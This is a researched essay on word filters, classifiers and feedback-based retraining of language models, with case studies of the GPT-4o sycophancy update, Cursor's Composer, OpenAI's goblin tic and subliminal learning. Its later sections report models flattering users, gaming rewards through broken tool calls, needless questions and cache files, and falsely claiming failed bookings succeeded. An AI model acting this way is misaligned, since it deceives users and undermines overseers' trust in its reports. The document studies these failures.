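OpenAI said an internal tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and denied that anyone's privacy request was the cause, according to Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"*. A press report quoted by Mind Matters describes the tool as a privacy tool and adds that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI blocks some names on purpose and added this one by accident. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several of the other names still caused an error after OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer",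 which is consistent with that explanation.

Willison points out that many of the people on the list had complained that ChatGPT had defamed them. In 2023, ChatGPT made up claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, and Willison says he settled with OpenAI out of court. If OpenAI blocked his name for that reason, the filter kept ChatGPT from repeating the claims to the public but did not correct whatever in the model had produced them, and a company using the API could still have received them.

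A name is also a poor way to identify a person. A report collected by the AI Incident Database (2024) estimates that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer. It gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes the name, and whose whole task would end because of that one match.

The harm from a false match depends on what the software does next. Copilot's filter withheld a suggestion, but the programmer could type the line by hand, while ChatGPT's filter ended the conversation. Amazon's word filter can record matches without blocking them, so an operator who isn't sure of a new entry can collect its matches for a week and read them before deciding whether to block it.

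### China's standard for generative AI

China has included word lists in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for AI services that generate text, images or other content for the public. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is an English translation of it from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The letters GB/T mean the standard is recommended, but officials can use it when they register and test services, so companies have good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

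The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest concern matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. A keyword list based on these categories would contain some terms that companies elsewhere also block, and others that serve only to limit political speech.

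Under the standard, a company must filter all its training data, and the permitted methods include keywords, classifiers and human checks. It must also check what users type, by keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited content. If a model runs on the user's own device, the device must check the output with a keyword list or similar technology and update the list when it is online. The standard refers companies to a companion document, GB/T 45652, for the safety of training data.

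At least 90% of the model's answers to test questions must be free of the 31 risks. This applies to the raw output, before any other software processes it. A company therefore has to meet the target by choosing different training data or training the model further, rather than by filtering out bad answers with a blocklist.

The standard also forbids a model to play safe by refusing everything. It must decline questions that are plainly extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. An appendix of reference methods gives the numbers:

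| Item | Reference value |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly |
| Questions for testing output | At least 2,000, updated at least monthly |
| Refusal of questions the model should decline | At least 95% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At most 5% |

The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so companies choose most of the 10,000 entries themselves. Amazon's word filter also accepts at most 10,000 entries.

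Testers measure refusals on samples of at least 300 questions that a model should answer, and it may wrongly refuse up to 15 in a sample of 300. The questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot like Zo, which avoided politics altogether, would fail. The answers must still avoid harming the national image.

The appendix sets no such limit for the keyword list. It requires a minimum length but no minimum precision, and a longer list will usually produce more false matches. Testers may also use keywords to judge whether the model's answers are acceptable. An imprecise list would then fail harmless answers, and a list with low recall would pass bad ones. The appendix partly guards against this by requiring a separate check by people, who must also find at least 90% of the answers acceptable.

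After an important update, a company has to repeat its safety assessment. The standard also suggests keeping a bank of risky questions, in effect a probe set, and retesting the model whenever it changes. Monthly updates to the bank keep the questions current but make model versions harder to compare. If a model scores 94% in May and 91% in June on different questions, the questions may account for the difference. A company can avoid this by keeping some questions fixed.

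CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Updating keywords weekly is probably among the easier measures. A full round of human checks after each important update takes much more work, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to decide that an update wasn't important.

### Do classifiers make fewer mistakes?

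Davidson and colleagues also trained a fairly simple classifier on their tweets, using short word sequences, grammar and sentiment as clues. Its precision was 91% and its recall 90% over all three categories, but 44% and 61% for hate speech alone.

The gap comes mostly from the small number of hateful tweets. Out of 1,000 tweets in the sample, about 50 were hateful, and the classifier caught about 30 of them. It also mislabeled 5% of the 760 offensive tweets as hate speech, adding 38 false alarms, and 2% of the harmless ones, adding another 3.

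The classifier's precision of 44% is still far better than the word list's 5%. But it missed almost 40% of the hateful tweets in the sample, all of which the list had caught. The researchers trained the final version on the whole dataset before using it to label those tweets, so it might do worse on new ones.

Single words also misled the classifier. It misjudged some friendly tweets because they contained words such as "gay" or "queer", including one from a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role. It did not flag a tweet that contained no slur but claimed that people who weren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants had no right to be alive in the United States. In effect, it had learned part of a word list from the examples. It had also learned the readers' tendency to regard racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive.

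Later classifiers can read longer passages. O'Brien and colleagues used one that could read up to 8,192 tokens at a time and was trained on nearly 200,000 documents. Veale hopes that large language models will go further and recognise offence that comes from a whole sentence rather than any one word. Xu and colleagues' tests on BlenderBot support the general idea, but they mainly measured how much abuse got through, and a classifier can do well on that measure while still flagging harmless sentences because they contain particular words. A company has to test for this error using such sentences, much as the Chinese standard tests for wrongful refusals.

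Lists and classifiers can also work in sequence. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training set with a simple text search, and only the rest went to the classifier. The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Here the list should be long, because the classifier can correct false matches but never receives the documents the list misses. Davidson and colleagues' advice to use a short list applies when no further check follows.

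The classifier gives each document a score, and the researchers had to choose the score at which to remove it. In the smaller, higher-quality dataset used at the end of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents. The classifier reduced this to about 5% with a very cautious threshold of 0.0105, and to 2% with a threshold of 0.5. Each reduction kept more harmless documents but also more sensitive ones. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but did not include it in their main tests.

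## Models retrained on user feedback, 2025 to 2026

Filtering training data helps only if the unwanted material is in the data. Companies also train models on users' reactions to replies, which can create new habits because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Users react to a reply by rating it, keeping or undoing an edit, or complaining in their next message, and the company turns these reactions into numbers. In a code editor, nearly every suggestion gets a reaction, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Most chat replies get none, so a company may train a second model to predict how users would react.

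Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can put a heart on a reply:

1. Collect a million replies, each with the conversation before it, and record whether the user gave a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the team chose the examples to make hearts more common (10%).
2. Train a small model to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart.
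3. Have the chatbot write four replies to the same prompt, score them and train it on the best one.
4. Do the same with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and penalise large departures from the original model.

The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight given to hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
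|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The retrained versions were more cheerful but tended to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and one reply to a user's greeting included "It was nice chatting with you". In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart, because people often leave one when they finish a chat.

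The goodbyes added few hearts. If a reply with "bye" still had twice the usual chance of a heart, the 20,800 extra goodbyes per million replies would explain only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the cheerful tone. Blocking "bye" would have hidden the habit without removing it, as with the shop assistant's "snails".

Jain gives the rule behind Cursor's training on accepted and rejected code suggestions, which shows why a model picks up such habits:

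∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, π(*a* | *s*, θ) for the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* for the reward. The left side is the direction to change the weights to raise the average reward, *J*. This change makes actions with a positive reward more likely and actions with a negative reward less likely. The formula includes the size of the reward but not the reason for it. Meta's method is different, but it would also treat a heart for good advice the same as a heart for a friendly goodbye.

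### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's first report on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

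OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

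Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches when the ratings count for one third, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI did not publish its real weights or a test of the update without the new signal.

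The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat, and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that this version, known internally as HH, stood out from a handful of candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

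Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the workplace chat service Slack to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines required models to avoid it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

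OpenAI released the update because users who tried it in an A/B test liked it, and later called the decision to release it "the wrong call". The test was a weak check because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on these measures.

Users began complaining almost at once. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and decided on Sunday 27 April to withdraw the model. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's software adds to every conversation. The change took effect quickly because it did not alter the model's weights. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

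The previous version, from late March, was also too agreeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the one OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The harmful conversations they describe took place throughout the spring and summer, so an update that lasted a few days can't account for all of them.

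### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up facts) as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and might let some users opt in to try models early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small.

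These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice a sycophantic model before releasing it, but they don't remove the reason training produces one. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, but users give a thumbs-up within seconds and may need months to find out that a business plan the model praised was bad. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and thought a full solution would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

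OpenAI also faced commercial pressure in the other direction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done well. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that fans of the model were protesting.

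### Why a word filter would have missed it

One user mockingly asked the updated GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". No sensible blocklist would contain "has" or "potential", and the same reply could be reasonable about a better idea.

Whether agreement is sycophantic depends on what the user wrote. "You're right" is correct if the user has added up a bill properly and sycophantic if the total is wrong. A word filter treats the two replies the same. If OpenAI had blocked words such as "genius" and "brilliant", the model would still have approved of bad ideas.

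A probe set can test for sycophancy directly. The tester asks the same factual question twice, with the user in the prompt favouring a different answer each time. If the model changes its answer to match, it is following the user's opinion. The tester can also submit the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

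OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor changes its coding model far more often. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described each cycle for Composer:

1. The editor on the user's computer records how the user responds to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and derives rewards from the responses.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
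4. It runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and begins again.

Each retraining cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because Jain's formula holds only for actions taken by the current model, and data collected before the weights change come from a different one. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data makes a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it is still useful. Jain's team needed only 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle for Cursor's smaller model, Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day.

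Cursor trains on live use because it finds people harder to simulate than computers. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in a podcast published with Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes detect when its environment is simulated, and then uses tricks that earn reward there.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't tell whether the smaller changes are more than noise. Even with a million prompts per version, the 9.7% rise in hearts in the Meta study had a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%, because hearts are so rare.

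Composer 1.5 was also no longer Cursor's newest model when Cursor published these results. Techzine's *Cursor’s advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* had reported the release of Composer 2 on 20 March, six days earlier. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Techzine attributes the gain to better pretraining and to reinforcement learning on long coding tasks.

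OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong by trying out the model, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time for people to do that with each version. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions. It tests every new model offline, has its own staff use it, and runs an A/B test.

Small losses can also add up when releases are frequent. Suppose each checkpoint is 0.1 points worse on some skill than the one before, too little for the evaluation suite to detect. At nearly five releases a day, the loss comes to more than 3 points in a week. To catch this, a company has to compare each new checkpoint with a fixed older one as well as with the one just before it.

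### Two faults in Composer's rewards

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call isn't counted. Training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and because the probabilities must sum to one, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In this example they would now earn −1, so even an attempt with a small chance of success would have a higher expected reward.

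The other fault was harder to recognise because it involved clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Nothing in the reward discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

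Someone who looked only at the quality of the edits could have mistaken this for progress. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are easy and users keep 95% of the edits, while 40 are hard and users keep half. Users keep 77 of the 100 edits. If the model instead asks questions on all the hard requests, it makes only 60 edits and users keep 57 of them, or 95%. The rate rises by 18 percentage points, but users get 20 fewer useful edits. A company therefore has to track how often the model edits as well as what share of its edits users keep.

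### Do real users make faults harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to earn reward without doing the work, but they argue that it also makes such cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want".

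That condition failed with GPT-4o. Users' ratings helped cause the fault, and their approval in the A/B test helped it get through the release process. Real users did eventually expose it, which partly supports Cursor, but they did so by complaining publicly after OpenAI had released the model to everyone. Filtering out hostile users, as Meta's researchers tried with BlenderBot, would not have solved this, because people who enjoy flattery rate it sincerely.

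Programmers are probably harder to fool than people looking for encouragement, since they can run the code. But they can react only to what they notice, so an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code as long as a good one, and would then count as a success.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

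In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. When only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from clues in their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Such targeting would hardly change an average over all users. The retrained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so adding one of those tests to the release checks might not be enough. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

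Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users, and they acknowledge that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real people. The booking example still weakens Cursor's argument, because even users who aren't gullible would be satisfied with a confirmed booking until they arrived at the airport.

Cursor's examples also support monitoring more than complaints. Its engineers found the excessive questions by tracking the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken tool calls. Meta's team found the needless goodbyes by reading conversations and counting how often a word appeared, while heart reactions were increasing.

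Both companies were reporting on themselves. OpenAI had reason to play down the warnings it received, but it was describing a failure that millions of people had seen, and the New York Times interviews confirm the main events. Cursor was promoting its product and chose which faults to describe. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside team's attempt to reproduce Cursor's earlier work on Tab. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had an AI model rate the code suggestions from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 4.5 to 6.9, which suggests that the training method works but doesn't show that programmers would have preferred the results.

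Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, came out on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to harder simulated tasks and new training methods, among other things, and doesn't mention live retraining. In one kind of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. The model once recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file and earned the reward without doing the intended work. Cursor's monitoring tools caught this in simulation.

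## How a word habit spread through OpenAI's models, 2025 to 2026

Users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but a reward signal that OpenAI designed itself led its later models to overuse the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming, and the company found the cause only months later.

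GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and both users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI broke the count down by personality. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, such as Friendly or Professional, and added a matching system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per reply was therefore

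(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times the rate in all other replies. A chart that OpenAI published with its account compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

The prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of this, although the parts OpenAI published don't mention any creature. The habit seemed to grow from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training had strengthened it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in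 scores.

### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other replies. A model's personalities all use the same weights, so training one can change the others. During training, OpenAI tracked mentions in replies with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

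The figures from live use look different, with a rise of 64% in the default personality and 3,881% in Nerdy. The chart compares two released models that may differ in many other ways, so the two sets of figures need not agree. But OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, and it is unclear how much of the habit spread.

Reusing the model's outputs also reinforced the habit. According to OpenAI, answers the model wrote during training became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, so each creature word in them made more such words likely.

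Suppose 2 in 10,000 answers contain "goblin", and developers are one and a half times as likely to keep an answer with the word as one without it. A model that imitates the kept answers will use the word in about 3 of 10,000 answers. After five such rounds, the figure is about 15. If the developers then stop favouring the word, the figure should stay near 15, because each new model still imitates answers that contain the word at that rate.

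OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained copies of each model to say "goblin", each under one of 15 system prompts, then counted mentions under the other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed mostly under the prompt used in training.

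The researchers measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) compared with no special prompt. The larger the change, the less the habit spread. Averaged over goblins and three other behaviours, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The Nerdy personality is presumably somewhat different from the default, so if the same pattern applied, much of the habit should have stayed within Nerdy. That fits OpenAI's figures from live use better than its figures from training.

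The order of training also affected how far a habit spread. For each model, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average rate of mentions under other prompts from the rate under the training prompt. When they trained a model to say "goblin" under a special prompt, the gap was 63.5 percentage points. When they first trained it to do so without a special prompt, and then with one, the gap was 4.8 points. The smaller gap is partly unavoidable, because a model that already mentions goblins under every prompt can't show a large difference. But earlier training on a different behaviour also made later habits spread further, and commercial models go through many rounds of training.

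Zhao and colleagues also found a way to contain a habit. They penalised changes to the model's behaviour under a reference prompt while training it under another. In a test with reward signals, this cut a model's rate of cheating on coding tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. However, they trained the goblin habit from examples that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's reward only favoured it.

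### Removing the reward, the examples and the word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which removed the prompt that had produced most of GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins and gremlins. The mentions dropped without any change to the model's weights.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. A company needs to do both to stop the habit from returning, because a model can still learn it from old examples after the reward is removed, and training with the reward can teach it again even if those examples are filtered out.

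A developer needs to know which words to filter. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics like "goblin", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Filtering only "goblin" would have missed the other tics, but filtering every animal would have removed many useful examples.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the strongest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from reused answers.

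OpenAI therefore added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Willison (2026) published the wording on 28 April. The instruction names six creatures and tells the model never to talk about them or any others "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that public discussion of the obsession led OpenAI to publish its explanation on 29 April.

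The instruction still lets a programmer writing a fantasy game ask for goblins, but it only makes the words less likely, whereas an enforced ban would block them. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the instruction, for users who liked the goblins.

### Counting words as a monitor

Whether a company could catch such a habit early depends on how common the word is and how many replies it counts. Suppose 2 in 10,000 replies normally contain "goblin", and the rate then rises by 175%, to 5.5 in 10,000. An engineer sets an alarm that would go off by chance at most once in 1,000 checks:

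| Replies counted | Expected before | Expected after | Alarm goes off at | Chance of catching the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 2.75 | 6 | About 6% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 55 | 36 | More than 99% |

In the small sample, three mentions mean very little, because chance produces three or more about 8% of the time. In the large sample, the count typically varies by about √20, or 4.5, around the expected 20, so 55 is far outside the normal range. A 52% rise, like that of "gremlin", is much harder to catch. From the same starting rate, it would raise the expected count in 100,000 replies from 20 to about 30, and the alarm would miss it about four times in five.

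This calculation assumes that mentions are independent. One story about a goblin can easily use the word 40 times, so the engineer should count replies that contain the word, not every occurrence.

A small sample can easily miss a rare habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong published before OpenAI's explanation, reported a hand-run test with about ten answers per prompt from each of five GPT models. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once in ten answers, and the three later models never did. The post cited the results as evidence that training with human feedback had not caused the habit. But a model that mentions goblins in 1% of its answers will not mention them in any of ten answers about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one mention would require about 300 answers.

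Some of the questions also tested a model's choice of word in a puzzle, which is weak evidence of the metaphors it uses when it explains code. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten. GPT-5.5 never did, although it was the model with the instruction against goblins.

OpenAI counted "goblin" in November only because a researcher had noticed the word and suggested counting it. The company could instead monitor every common word, but checking 50,000 words with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce an average of 50 false alarms per check, even if nothing had changed.

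A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million per word, would give the company a false alarm in only about one check in 20. The alarm for "goblin" would then go off at 46 mentions in 100,000 replies instead of 36, and would catch the 175% rise about nine times out of ten. Or the company could keep the looser threshold and recount the flagged words in a second sample of 100,000 replies. This would remove nearly all the false alarms and still catch the rise more than 99% of the time, but it requires counting twice as many replies.

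*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kobak and colleagues of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. Kobak and colleagues looked for words that had become unusually common and used them to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This method can reveal a change across a large collection, but it can't show who wrote a particular abstract.

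A real rise in a word's use can still be harmless, such as when users ask about Halloween costumes. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. They recommend comparing a model's text with other text written for a similar purpose and audience. For example, a company could count "goblin" only in replies to users who had not mentioned a creature.

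The company also has to record which model wrote each reply, and a product name isn't enough. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company, replaced the model behind one of its services with a version meant to repeat itself less. Customers' programs kept using the same name for it. Anyone who counted words under that name across the change would have mixed replies from two models.

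Breaking the count down by personality helps because a large change in a small group has a much smaller effect on the total. A sample of 100,000 replies would contain about 2,500 from Nerdy. At the invented rate of 2 in 10,000, those replies would contain half a mention on average. After a rise of 3,881%, they would contain about 20, while the total would only double if nothing else changed. The engineer could tell from the total that something had changed, but would need the breakdown to find out where. The breakdown also requires more comparisons, so checking 50,000 words separately in six personalities would produce 300 false alarms instead of 50.

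As with the shop assistant's "snails", the company has to count words before it filters the model's output. If it blocks "goblin" in finished replies but trains on the unfiltered drafts, the habit can keep growing while the count in public replies stays at zero.

An instruction is harder to correct for than a blocklist because it changes the text as the model writes it, so there is no unfiltered draft in which to count words. The engineer has to rerun a sample of the same requests without the instruction. OpenAI has published a command that lets outsiders do this with GPT-5.5 in Codex.

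### A preference passed on through numbers

Filtering out creature words removes the examples in which a model could copy them directly. But a model can sometimes acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*. They trained a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", a common way to make smaller or cheaper models. The design has been repeated with open models by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*:

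1. Give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves owls, for example, and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train the student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on these answers.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

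As a control, the researchers trained another student on numbers from a model that had no such prompt. If only the first student names the teacher's favourite more often, the preference must have come through the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

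The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen and also tested preferences for actors and politicians. In the most extreme case, the student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

The results were uneven, however. After training on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen named the favored animal less often than the control did. In the animal tests, the share of its answers that gave only an animal's name, as requested, also fell from about 99% to 50%. Ministral 8B, a French model, showed almost no effect with any preference.

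### Why the student usually has to share the teacher's base model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They gave a model the same requests with and without the prompt about its favourite animal and averaged the difference in its internal activations:

*v* = average of [*h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*)],

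where *h* stands for the activations and *x* for a request. This average is a steering vector, a set of numbers that someone can add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost nothing of the preference. When they added it to a teacher without the prompt, the student did learn the preference.

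Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector, because that vector makes the numbers easier to predict. In a copy of the same model, it also makes the student more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. A different model represents animals and numbers differently, so the changes that help it predict the numbers may have nothing to do with owls. Blank and colleagues found that a vector from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict. Their account also explains why some preferences do not pass even between copies. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make Qwen name those animals, and its students did not learn to prefer them.

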